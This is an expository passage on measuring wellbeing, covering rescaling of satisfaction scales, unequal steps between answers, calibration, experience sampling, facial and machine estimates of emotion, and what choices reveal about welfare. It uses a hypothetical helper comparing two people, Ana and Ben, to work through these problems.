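There is also evidence that some people do rescale. When Prati and Senik asked Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed in five years, 42% said it was now higher and 20% said it was lower. For the worst possible life, 18% said higher and 32% said lower. Only 9% thought both ends had moved up, which counts against a uniform upward shift and better fits a stretching of the scale. Still, 30% noticed no change at either end, and people may not be good at noticing such changes.

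The case of Ukraine is more persuasive. Average reported satisfaction there was 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, the second year of the full-scale Russian invasion. But when Ukrainians interviewed in 2023 were asked to rate their satisfaction five years earlier, their average answer was 6.56. With the correction, satisfaction fell to 3.26 if the scale shrank, or 2.66 if it shifted down. The two surveys had different respondents, and people living through a war may well have remembered peacetime as better than it was. Still, the reported scores, taken at face value, imply that the average Ukrainian felt no worse in 2023 than before the invasion. It is more plausible that people had lowered their standards for a good life and so rated a worse life more generously.

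Prati and Senik also check whether corrected scores track events in people's lives. In the German panel, events such as marriage, unemployment and bereavement explain 1.1% of the yearly changes in reported satisfaction, and 1.5% or 2.2% of the corrected changes, depending on the version of the correction. In a British sample with more detailed questions, a similar set of events explains about 3% of the reported changes and 10% or more of the corrected ones. In Germany, having a child is associated with a fall in reported satisfaction but a rise in the stretch-only version, which would suggest that new parents feel better but rate their satisfaction by a stricter standard.

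These checks cannot settle the question either. In the shift-only version, the corrected change is the difference between a person's present and remembered scores, apart from the constant for memory. If people infer their past satisfaction from what has happened to them since, as Easterlin supposed, events will explain that difference well even when the memories are wrong. Both scores also come from the same interview, so the effect of a passing bad mood partly cancels out, whereas it adds noise to a comparison of interviews a year apart.

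### Unequal steps

Even if everyone uses the scale in the same way and never rescales, averages can mislead, because the answers might be only ordinal, ranking feelings without measuring the gaps between them.

Two imaginary towns, each with ten people, show the problem. In Ashby everyone answers "pretty happy". In Barton four people answer "not too happy", one answers "pretty happy" and five answer "very happy". If we score the answers 1, 2 and 3, Ashby averages 2.0 and Barton 2.1, so Barton seems happier. But if the step from "pretty" to "very" is half as large as the step from "not too" to "pretty", the scores should be 1, 2 and 2.5, and Barton's average falls to 1.85, below Ashby's. Ashby has the higher average whenever the lower step is more than 1.25 times as large as the upper one.

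Rescoring can't always reverse a ranking. If Barton had fewer people than Ashby in the lowest category and more in the highest, it would come out ahead however we spaced the answers. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that even this wouldn't show that Barton is happier on average, because people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. Everyone in Ashby who says "pretty happy" might be on the verge of saying "very happy". Bond and Lang conclude that the conditions for ranking two groups' average happiness without further assumptions are unlikely ever to be met, and they find that the data don't meet them in nine prominent areas of happiness research.

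The usual remedy is to assume that feelings in each group follow a bell curve. Bond and Lang show that this works only if the two curves are equally wide. Two real groups hardly ever have exactly the same spread. Suppose one group has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and another has an average of 5.8 and a standard deviation of 2. The first group is happier on average. Now suppose the scale is changed so that each point of feeling counts for more than the point below it by a constant percentage. This gives extra weight to the happiest people, and the more varied group has more of them. Once the percentage exceeds about 26, the second group has the higher average. The survey answers fit both scales equally well.

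Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, accept that rescoring answers can mathematically reverse a result, but argue that this does not ruin the research. They trace reversals to factors that raise happiness at some levels and lower it at others. Between 1973 and 2006, as incomes in the United States grew, the share of Americans who were "very happy" fell, but so did the share who were "not too happy". If the steps between answers are scored as equal, average happiness fell slightly. It rose if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is scored as more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". No scoring makes that rise statistically significant, so rescoring does not refute the Easterlin paradox in these data.

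If an influence moves people in the same direction all along the scale, rescoring cannot reverse its effect. Bond and Lang's method can reverse it, but only by assuming that the influence has the opposite effect somewhere in the extremes, although the survey shows no such effect. Kaiser and Vendrik call these reversals highly speculative. That is a reasonable judgement about the burden of proof, but it doesn't refute the claim that the answers alone cannot rule out such reversals.

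They also argue that many of the scales needed for a reversal are absurd. On a scale from 0 to 10, one of the milder candidates makes each step 2.72 times as large as the one below, so the step from 9 to 10 is more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. If people used this scale, someone who moved from 9 to 10 would gain more than someone who rose from 0 to 9.

### Evidence that the steps are roughly equal

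Researchers have looked for evidence of how people space the answers on a scale. In a 1988 experiment that Prati and Senik recount, Bernard van Praag and colleagues asked people which ages they would call young, somewhat young, middle-aged, somewhat old and old. The subjects divided the lifespan into equal stretches of 15 years, although the labels did not require it.

Andrew Oswald tested the reporting function on height, which can be measured directly. He asked people to rate how tall they were and compared their ratings with their actual heights. In 2008 he reported that the relation was close to a straight line, which suggests that each step up the scale corresponds to about the same number of centimetres. The result carries over to happiness only if people use both scales alike, and they may not, because they can compare their height with other people's by sight but can't do this with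 happiness.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022) compared reported satisfaction with behaviour. They found that the less satisfied people are with a job or a home, the more likely they are to leave it, and that the relation is again nearly a straight line. A fall from 8 to 6 therefore predicts about the same increase in leaving as a fall from 6 to 4. This shows that the numbers carry more information than a ranking of moods on the day. But it shows that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in feeling only if the chance of leaving rises evenly with felt dissatisfaction, which nobody has measured separately.

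Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people directly about the spacing between answers on a life satisfaction scale. For the 2026 version of the paper, 1,127 people in Britain and the United States rated their life satisfaction and then dragged markers for the eleven answers along a line, so that the distances matched how they had understood the scale. The markers started in random positions. Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure of how much the gaps vary runs from 0, when all gaps are equal, to 1, when a single gap takes up the whole line. The average was 0.174 after they excluded careless respondents and corrected for markers that people hadn't bothered to move.

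They call this mildly uneven. Markers left in their random positions would average about 0.3, so people's spacing is clearly closer to equal than random spacing would be, but not extremely close. Some of the unevenness is probably because the task is difficult. Three other methods, including Oswald's height test, gave similar results.

This measure also helps to judge how plausible each reversal is. The ranking of Ashby and Barton reverses at an unevenness of 0.11, well within the range that people report. Reversing the American result takes 0.36, about twice the average, but that average comes from an eleven-point scale, and people may space three options less evenly.

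Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 25% of the estimates could change direction under some plausible spacing of the answers. If the answers were only ranks, so that any spacing was allowed, about 60% could. These reversals are possible rather than established, because each requires the uneven steps to fall in particular places. Results with strong statistical support mostly keep their direction. Comparisons of size are less reliable, and even modest unevenness can greatly change the estimate of how much extra income makes up for unemployment. A helper can therefore trust the surveys more on whether something improves people's lives than on how much.

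### Strict and generous markers

All of this concerns how the numbers are spaced on a scale that people share. But if Ben is a stricter marker than Ana, his 7 means more satisfaction than her 7, even if they both space the numbers evenly.

In 2023 the economist Daniel Benjamin and his co-authors proposed adjusting for this with calibration questions, in which everyone rates the same thing. Differences between their answers then reveal differences in how they use the scale. Suppose Ana and Ben both read descriptions of two imaginary lives. Ana rates them 4 and 8, while Ben rates them 3 and 6. Ben's three-point gap corresponds to Ana's four-point gap, so each of his points is worth 1.33 of hers, and his 3 corresponds to her 4. If Ben rates his own life 7, which is four points above his 3, his rating converts to 4 + 4 × 1.33, or 9.3, on Ana's scale.

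The adjustment assumes that Ana and Ben agree about how good the imaginary lives are, but they may not. Ben may give a low mark to a character who earns 50,000 a year because he sincerely thinks that such a person must be miserable, as he would be himself. His mark then reflects habituation, and treating it as strict marking would make him look more satisfied than he is. Asking about something neutral, such as a stranger's height, avoids this problem, but it works only if people who mark heights strictly also mark their lives strictly. According to Kaiser and Lepinteur, Benjamin and his co-authors found support for the view that a person's use of scales is a stable trait across topics.

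Individual differences matter less when comparing large groups, if they average out. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that how unevenly people space the scale has little to do with their observable characteristics. Strictness may be more closely related to them. In Prati and Senik's data, older people rescale less than younger ones, so a correction that suits one age group could be wrong for another. Averaging also doesn't help a helper who is comparing only Ana and Ben.

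### From satisfaction scores to utilities

People may care more about a step from 4 to 6 on a life-satisfaction scale than one from 6 to 8, even if both are equally large changes in satisfaction. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) used gambles to measure this difference. They showed 300 people in Britain five imaginary lives, ranging from one with a wonderful job, close friends and daily sport to one of illness, loneliness and unpaid bills. The median satisfaction ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

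The participants then made medical decisions for themselves. One choice was between the middle life for certain and a treatment that would lead to the next better life or, with some probability, the next worse one. The researchers started with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome and lowered it step by step, as far as one in a million, until the participant accepted. If someone is indifferent when the chance of the worse outcome is p, then

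U(middle) = p U(worse) + (1 − p) U(better),

which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method with lives in place of incomes. It follows that the loss from middle to worse counts (1 − p) / p times as much as the gain from middle to better.

The median participant refused the treatment when the chance of the worse outcome was 1 in 2 and accepted it when the chance was 1 in 5. Cooper and colleagues put the tipping point at about 0.32, so a fall from 6 to 4 counts about 2.2 times as much as a rise from 6 to 8. Participants also chose between two policies for a whole population, one giving everyone the middle life and the other giving some people a better life and some a worse one. They knew that the policy would affect them but not whether they would gain or lose. The median tipping point for this choice was about 0.14, so the loss counted 6.1 times as much as the gain. Excluding gambles that involved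 death, 87% of participants were averse to unequal outcomes for society and 79% to risks for themselves. Their politics made no difference to either aversion.

Utilities like these change how one sums up a country's life satisfaction. The average in the United Kingdom was 7.45 in 2023. Cooper and colleagues calculated the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual mix of high and low scores. Based on participants' choices for themselves, that level was 6.99 using mean utilities and 6.80 using median utilities. Based on their choices for society, it was 6.53 and 5.69. A government that used the last figure would accept a fall of up to 1.76 points in average satisfaction to make everyone equally satisfied.

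That figure is uncertain, partly because many people treat a tiny chance of disaster as if it were much larger, and some of the chances in the study were tiny. When the researchers corrected for this with estimates from earlier experiments, the reductions from 7.45 shrank to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. Those experiments had not tested probabilities below 1 in 100, so the correction is itself a guess. The individual utility curves also fit well for only 53% of participants.

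A participant may refuse an even chance of 8 or 4 because she thinks falling to 4 would feel worse than rising to 8 would feel good, or because she dislikes gambling with her life, even if she expects the two changes to feel equally large. Either way, the resulting numbers are decision utilities. If the helper can lift either a person at 4 or a person at 6 by two points, the median personal choices give 2.2 times as much weight to helping the person at 4. Before applying that to Ana and Ben, the helper still has to know that a 4 from one means the same as a 4 from the other.

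## Momentary feelings, faces and bodies as evidence

To rate his life as a whole, Ben has to remember how he has been feeling, decide which parts of his life matter and turn the result into a number. The helper could instead ask him several times a day how he feels at that moment. Ben would then have little to remember and nothing to add up, though he would still have to choose a number. If the helper used a camera pointed at his face or a program that reads his messages, Ben wouldn't have to give a number.

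### Asking at random moments

In experience sampling, people carry a device that beeps at random times, and they report how they felt when it beeped. Researchers then average the answers. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, used this method with 49 patients with kidney failure who spent about nine hours a week connected to a machine that filtered their blood. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education.

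For a week, each participant carried a palmtop computer that beeped about every 90 minutes during the day. Each responded about 40 times, picking one of five answers from "very unpleasant" (−2) through "neutral" (0) to "very pleasant" (+2). Afterwards, participants estimated how they had felt that week and how they would feel in other circumstances.

| Average mood (−2 to +2) | Patients | Healthy people |
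|---|---|---|
| Sampled during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Same week, remembered | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The patients' sampled moods were 0.13 points lower than those of the healthy people, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from about 0.06 points higher for the patients to 0.32 points lower. If the answers are taken at face value, dialysis lowers people's mood slightly or not at all, whereas healthy people expected their mood on dialysis to be more unpleasant than pleasant.

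Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part. But those who declined but filled in a short questionnaire gave their typical mood as 0.74, so the volunteers were probably not unusually cheerful. All the patients had been on dialysis for at least three months, and nobody had sampled their moods when they first fell ill. The study therefore can't show how far their moods fell or how quickly they recovered.

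Sampling removes errors of memory. The healthy people, for example, remembered their week as 0.23 points worse than they had reported at the time. *Unraveling fatigue in hemodialysis patients* (2020), a later sampling study, concludes that patients who look back may overstate how tired they were.

Sampling doesn't remove differences in how people use the scale. Riis and colleagues say they cannot rule out that what a patient calls "very pleasant" would be only "slightly pleasant" to a healthy person. They doubt that this happens, because in earlier research on quality of life, patients and healthy people disagreed more when the points on the scale were clearly defined. But in that research people judged a condition, rather than reporting their mood when a beep sounded.

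The patients' estimates fit both explanations. They thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above what healthy people actually reported. Riis and colleagues infer that the patients did not realise how completely they had adapted. But patients who remembered good health accurately, and had since begun giving the same feelings higher ratings, would also rate it higher than healthy people do.

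### Happiness from one gamble to the next

In daily life, moods depend on countless events that researchers don't see. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, controlled the events instead. People chose repeatedly between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices they moved a slider to show how happy they were, which the researchers converted to a number from 0 to 100. This equation described the answers best:

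happiness(t) = w0 + w1 Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w2 Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w3 Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j.

Each sum covers all choices j up to the present one, t. CR is a certain reward that the person chose. EV is the expected value, or average payout, of a gamble that the person chose. RPE, the reward prediction error, measures surprise as the actual payout minus the expected value. The constant w0 is the person's usual level of happiness, and the other weights are in points of happiness per pound. The share of an effect that remains after each further choice is γ, which lies between 0 and 1.

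The following example uses invented values: w0 = 50, w2 = 4, w3 = 8 and γ = 0.5. The player takes three gambles in a row, so w1 is not used.

| Gamble | Payout | Expected value | Surprise | Immediate effect | Happiness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 or £0 | £2 | £1 | £1 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 50 + 12 = 62 |
| £3 or −£1 | −£1 | £1 | −£2 | 4 − 16 = −12 | 50 + 6 − 12 = 44 |
| £0 or −£2 | £0 | −£1 | £1 | −4 + 8 = 4 | 50 + 3 − 6 + 4 = 51 |

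The last gamble pays nothing but still makes the player happier, because the alternative was a loss. If the first two gambles had come in the opposite order, the player would have finished with the same £1 but a happiness of 57, since the good surprise would have been more recent.

The equation is closely related to the ratio model. A gamble that pays R adds w2 EV + w3 (R − EV), which we can rewrite as

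w3 (R − a EV), where a = 1 − w2/w3.

The expected value is the baseline, and a, here 0.5, is the strength of its effect. The formula uses pounds instead of logarithms. In the experiments, w2 was positive but smaller than w3, so a lay between 0 and 1. Because a depends on the ratio of these two weights, it also avoids one problem of scale use. A person who moves the slider twice as far for the same feeling doubles both weights, which leaves a unchanged.

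The first experiment had 26 participants, who each made 150 choices in a brain scanner. They started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier at the end than at the start. The equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings, and γ averaged 0.61, so a pound won five choices ago had 8% of the effect of a pound just won. Two further laboratory experiments, with 22 and 21 people, gave similar results, although many of these people had taken part in the first. In one of them, the researchers hid half the outcomes. Choosing a gamble with a good expected value made people happier even if they never learned the result.

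Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version into a smartphone game, which 18,420 unpaid people played. When they divided the players into 92 groups, all three weights were positive in every group. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021) repeated the research with a preregistered plan in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*. They mostly confirmed the results, according to FORRT's entry in an atlas of replications, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*.

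The smartphone data are weaker evidence for the exact equation than the number of players suggests. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, fitted three models to the data. Predictions from Rutledge and colleagues' equation had an average correlation of 0.60 with the players' ratings, against 0.59 for a model based on accumulated rewards and 0.56 for one based on surprise. The gambles' expected values were close to zero, so the payout and the surprise were nearly equal.

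Later work also changed the account of what counts as a surprise. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, varied the size of a prize independently of the chance of winning it. Happiness depended on whether people won more often than they expected, not on how much more money they got than they expected.

These games are very different from Ana and Ben's case. The gambles involved a few pounds and their effects faded within minutes, so we can't use them to find the value of *a* for a salary. The constant w0 is a limited guide to who is happier in general, because in healthy people it tends to be near the middle of the slider. *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors*, a study of depression, suggests that people may centre their ratings. It also found that w0 was related to depressive symptoms, so the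 constant carries some information about lasting mood.

### Faces and bodies

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on six common emotions for the popular belief that faces show what people feel, such as a smile showing happiness or a scowl showing anger. In studies with 4,487 participants in total, people made the expected face in only 22% of emotional episodes on average. The correlation between the intensity of the face and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31. Faces therefore indicate emotion better than chance, but a helper who relied on Ben's frowns to detect his sadness would miss most of it.

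People can also make the same face when they feel different things. They scowl when they are concentrating, and *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an experiment in which both a delightful task and a frustrating one made people smile. Suppose Ben is angry 5% of the time, and scowls in 22% of his angry moments and 5% of his other moments. Only about one in five of his scowls would then occur when he is angry. Both 5% figures are invented, because most published studies don't report how often people make a face without feeling the emotion.

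Faces are more informative in some situations than in others. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* reports on tennis players in competitive matches. The intensity of players' feelings correlated with the intensity of their expressions at 0.58 for positive emotions after won points and 0.64 for negative emotions after lost ones. These correlations are within each player, so differences in how expressive the players are don't affect them. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, speakers reported much more anger when researchers had tried to make them angry, but their faces showed no more anger than in the other conditions, and about as much joy as in the joyful condition.

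Bodily measures are hard to interpret, although they look more objective because nobody needs to judge whether a pulse has quickened. Barrett and colleagues found no measure of the body or brain, alone or in combination, that reliably identifies one emotion and no other. When people are angry, for example, their skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Individual studies often find a pattern that separates one emotion from another, such as anger from fear, but other studies fail to find the same pattern.

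Brain scans may be better at tracking how one person's feelings change from moment to moment. In Rutledge and colleagues' experiment, activity in the right anterior insula, a region linked to awareness of the body and emotions, rose with people's ratings as they answered the happiness question. But the researchers had first rescaled each person's ratings to have the same average and spread, which removes differences in level between people. They also found no relation between the strength of this response and how happy people were with their lives. A scan might therefore help show when Ben feels good without showing whether his good moments are better than Ana's.

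### Estimates by machine

Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, collected viewers' emotional responses to about 61,000 short videos, as well as rankings of how pleasant about 27,000 videos were to watch. They trained programs to predict both from the videos alone. They aimed to predict a typical audience's response, and discouraged others from using the data to judge how individuals feel.

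Researchers have since tested programs on individuals. In Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, 123 people shared 729 of their own social-media posts and marked which of 27 emotions each one expressed. Other people and five language models then tried to name the same emotions. Their answers were scored with F1, which is 1 if a reader names all the right emotions and no others. The language models scored 0.40, compared with 0.32 for readers of the writer's own age group, sex and race and 0.28 for other readers, but were still far from matching the writers' own answers.

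El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested how well programs could predict speakers' feelings from two-minute monologues. The speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. On a scale where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no agreement, the programs' agreement with the speakers was about 0.3 for how pleasant the feeling was and about zero for how calm or excited they felt. Human observers did no better. The best programs predicted observers' ratings of pleasantness about twice as well as the speakers' own, as expected, since they had learned from observers' ratings.

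Agreement on pleasantness rose to about 0.8 when speakers discussed something very important to them, and fell to nearly zero when the subject mattered little to them. A language model judged the importance, so human experts need to confirm this finding. If it holds, a program may be able to infer a good deal about Ben's feelings from a recording of him discussing his daughter, but almost nothing from one of him ordering lunch. The best language models of late 2026 are newer than those in these studies and may infer feelings more accurately, but no model can recover a feeling that left no trace in the recording.

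### What the signs are checked against

To find out whether a smile indicates happiness, researchers need to know when people are happy, which they usually learn by asking them. Barrett and colleagues describe this circularity. Researchers can instead rely on observers' judgements or assume that a situation produces a particular feeling, for example that electric shocks cause fear. Some tests of software don't measure the person's feelings at all. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a program passes if it gives a photograph the same label as the test's answer key.

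When researchers calibrate a sign of feeling, such as a smile, against self-reports, the resulting measure has the same unknown scale as the reports. Suppose a company trains a program on thousands of people's faces and happiness ratings. The program gives Ana and Ben the same score when they have the same expression, so comparing their scores assumes that the same expression means the same feeling in both of them. The company could instead train a separate program for each person. But if Ben gives lower ratings than Ana for the same feeling, his program will learn to give lower scores too.

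This makes it hard even to tell when a program is wrong. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the income, health and other characteristics of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. The models missed by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while an ordinary regression missed by 1.37. They also understated differences between countries. After adjusting for people's characteristics, countries' actual answers ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it, while most of the models' predictions stayed within half a point of it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues count this as an error, which it is if the goal is to predict survey answers. But if people in some countries give higher scores than equally satisfied people in others, part of what the models missed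 is a difference in how people use the scale, and the survey can't show how large that part is.

In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid rating scales. They had an AI model look at three emotional videos at a time and pick the odd one out, about seven million times. From these choices they built a map on which similar videos lie close together. This map matched the brain activity of five people watching the videos better than maps based on human ratings did. But they did not give people the same task, so the advantage may come from the AI model or its access to the images rather than from avoiding scales. A map of which feelings are alike also doesn't show how good any of them is or who feels them more strongly.

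### When several signs help

The helper can combine several signs into a good estimate even if each is inaccurate on its own. Suppose each sign estimates Ben's mood with a typical error of 2 points, and the errors are unrelated. The average of n signs then has a typical error of 2/√n, which is 1 point for four signs and half a point for sixteen. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) filmed 45,231 reactions to 2,185 videos. One person's face predicted their feelings only modestly, but the average facial reaction to a video predicted the average feeling people reported, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. The researchers had told participants to use their faces expressively, so these correlations are probably higher than they would be in ordinary life.

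Related errors don't average out in the same way. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

2 √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.25, four signs leave an error of 1.3 points, and adding more signs can't bring it below 1. The four language models that predicted life satisfaction all understated the effect of income and the differences between countries, so averaging their predictions would not remove these shared errors. The models that labelled social-media posts also generally agreed with one another more than human readers did, although they were often wrong about the people who wrote the posts.

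Different signs from one person can share errors too. If Ben dislikes showing his feelings, his face, voice and messages may all make him seem less moved than he is. Similarly, averaging forty answers from his palmtop would smooth out his passing moods but would not correct for his strict marking. Groups can also share such habits. Cowen and colleagues found that many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and Western countries even when people reported similar experiences, so filming more people in each country would not remove the difference.

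A constant habit of hiding feelings causes less error when the helper compares Ben with his earlier self. If he always hides half of what he feels, his face can still show whether he is recovering from the pay cut. Outward signs could also help detect rescaling. Suppose Ana laughs more than she did on her old salary but gives her mood the same number. If laughter still goes with her feelings as it did before, she probably feels better and now rates her mood more strictly. But the link between laughter and feeling may have changed, for instance because her new colleagues are funnier.

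## What choices show about welfare

Economists have tended to trust choices more than reports because choosing one thing means giving up another. When Ana takes one job, she gives up another, whereas she can call her life a 7 or laugh at a colleague's joke without giving anything up. Samuelson's theory of revealed preference requires only that choices be consistent. If Ana rents the flat near her office when she could have afforded the one by the sea, she must never rent the one by the sea when she could afford the one near her office. If all her choices pass tests of this kind, some ranking of the options explains them.

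It doesn't follow that options higher in the ranking are better for her. That takes a further argument:

1. People choose what they prefer.
2. They prefer what they expect to be best for them.
3. They expect correctly.
4. So what people choose is best for them.

The argument works well for choices like what to eat for lunch. Someone who has eaten hundreds of apples and oranges, and has nobody else to consider, will probably pick the fruit she enjoys more. The argument is weaker for choices of jobs, houses and gifts, and each premise fails in some of these cases.

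### Choosing an outcome and receiving it

Comerford and Lades (2021), in *Responsibility utility and the difference between preference and desirance*, retell an old joke about a grandmother on a train who takes the smaller of two slices of cake. When a fellow passenger later grabs the larger one, she is outraged. He replies that she has ended up with the slice she would have chosen anyway.

A grandmother may choose the smaller slice of cake even though she would rather have the larger one, because she doesn't want to be the person who takes it. Comerford and Lades call the pleasure or discomfort of being responsible for a choice "responsibility utility", and they call a person's ranking of outcomes that happen without her choosing them "desirance". The grandmother's choice shows how she ranks the slices when she is responsible for the result, but a helper handing out the cake needs to know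 how she ranks them when she isn't.

Researchers matched each of 100 online workers, who were earning $0.35 for a survey, with another worker. They asked each participant which would make them more satisfied, the other worker getting $0.35 or getting $0.50. Among participants who knew they would make the decision themselves, 73% said the $0.50 payment would, compared with 53% of those who knew a random process would decide.

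Comerford and Lades also measured responsibility utility, by multiplying how responsible people felt by how much better they would feel about paying the larger sum. When they held this measure constant, the gap between the groups shrank from about 20 percentage points to 14. The remaining gap is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 100, but it is still most of the original, so their conclusion that responsibility utility fully explains the gap is too strong. People may also have adjusted their answers about responsibility to fit the ranking they had just given.

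Other experiments support the general point. In one, researchers offered people a free pen if they swapped their lottery ticket for another with the same chance of winning. More than a third refused. People were more likely to refuse if they could see their ticket's number, and so might find out that they had given away the winner. The only disadvantage of swapping was that they might blame themselves if their original ticket won.

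An economist could keep the premise by describing the options more fully. The grandmother prefers "the small slice, politely chosen" to "the large slice, rudely taken", and she chooses what she prefers. But then we can't infer from her choice how she ranks "the large slice, served by a waiter", which is the only kind of option a helper can give her.

### Choosing something other than happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 Americans to imagine pairs of options and say which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. One pair was an $80,000 job that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a $140,000 job that allowed 6. Most people who answered both questions picked the same option both times.

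| Sample | Same answer to both | Happier with sleep, would choose money | Happier with money, would choose sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in a Denver waiting room | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| National telephone survey | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

Across all the pairs, choice and predicted wellbeing agreed 83% of the time. The disagreements nearly all favoured money, whereas careless mistakes should go in both directions. In all seven pairs where one option offered more money, people were more inclined to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier. The students also compared a career that followed their interests with a more practical one. Among those who expected a difference in happiness, 35% thought they would be happier following their interests but would choose the practical career, and only 3% said the reverse.

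As a check, Benjamin and colleagues offered the students an apple or an orange. Only 5% of the answers conflicted, with no clear direction, so the method doesn't seem to create disagreements by itself.

These choices were hypothetical, and people may act differently when real money is at stake. But a later study by the same group compared medical students' real rankings of hospital training posts with how happy they expected to be in each, and again found differences.

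Benjamin and colleagues found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status all helped to explain people's choices, even when predicted happiness was held constant. Predicted happiness was still by far the best single predictor. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that choices that go against predicted happiness aren't mistakes, and that researchers have misread what people want.

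People sometimes give up happiness for other things, and how far their choices still show what is best for them depends on the theory of welfare. According to hedonism, a student who gives up happiness for status chooses something worse for herself. On a desire theory, the choice may be good for her, because status is one of the things she wants. But if she chooses for her family's sake, as a mother might take on hardship for her children, her own life may go worse even on that theory.

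### Forecasting feelings

Someone who wants only to be happy still has to predict what will make her happy. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, describe two systematic errors people make in doing this. They underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to (the focusing illusion). When Ana compares two job offers, for example, she may give too much weight to salary and too little to her future colleagues, because the offers list only the salary.

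In 2006 Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler argued that people often fail to choose what they will enjoy, for instance when they shop for next week's food while hungry. The underlying tendency is to expect future tastes to be more like present ones than they will be, which George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin had named projection bias. Someone with this bias will also tend to judge a future salary by what she is used to now.

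In the ratio model, ignoring habituation can lead someone to make a choice that leaves her worse off. Suppose Ana still earns 30,000, is fully used to it, and is offered 60,000 to work nights. With a = 0.6, the raise adds 0.69 to her yearly utility at first and 0.28 once she is used to it. Working nights takes away 0.5 a year and never gets easier. If she ignores habituation, she expects to be 0.19 better off every year and takes the job. Once she is used to the raise, she is 0.22 a year worse off. If she foresaw half of the fading, she would expect the raise to add 0.49 a year and would narrowly turn the job down.

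Ben makes the opposite error. Before his pay cut, he would have expected a lasting loss of 0.69, but the actual lasting loss is 0.28, so he might have given up a great deal to keep his old salary. A helper who judged the salary's worth to him by what he was willing to give up would overestimate it.

Riis and colleagues' dialysis study is evidence that people make this error, unless patients use the mood scale differently. The error should be smaller where people have had practice, so Ana should make a smaller error about lunch, which she has eaten many times, than about doubling her income, which she has done only once.

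### What choices reveal about a baseline

Even if all three premises hold and Ana and Ben always choose whatever gives them the highest utility, their choices might not show what they are used to.

In the ratio model, u = ln c − a ln r, the term a ln r is the same for every option a person can choose, as long as the baseline r stays fixed, so it doesn't affect which option they prefer. Suppose Ana and Ben can each choose between 60,000 for certain and a gamble that pays 120,000 with probability p and 30,000 otherwise. Whether a is 0, 0.6 or 1, both are indifferent at p = 0.5, because ln 60,000 lies halfway between ln 30,000 and ln 120,000. Yet at a = 0.6 Ana's utility is 0.83 higher than Ben's, and no choice between gambles over present income would reveal the difference.

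In the subtractive model, u = ln(c − a r), the baseline affects choices. Economists measure caution by relative risk aversion, which indicates how strongly a person dislikes risking a given share of her income. It is defined as −c u″(c)/u′(c), where u′ is the slope of the utility curve and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For the subtractive model this works out as

relative risk aversion = c / (c − a r).

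With a = 0.25, Ana's is 60 / (60 − 7.5) = 1.14 and Ben's is 60 / (60 − 30) = 2. Ben is more cautious because he needs 30 of his 60 to keep up the life he is used to. A loss of 10 takes a third of what he has left, but less than a fifth of what Ana has left. If each faces an even chance of earning 40,000 or 80,000, Ana would accept about 56,000 for certain instead, and Ben would accept about 52,400. The ratio model gives 56,600 for both.

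The helper can also work backwards to estimate a. A risk aversion of 2 at an income of 60 implies that a × r = 30, and dividing by Ben's old income of 120 gives a = 0.25. Ana's gambles also give 0.25. This agreement is some evidence for the model, since two people with unrelated attitudes to risk would be unlikely to give the same value.

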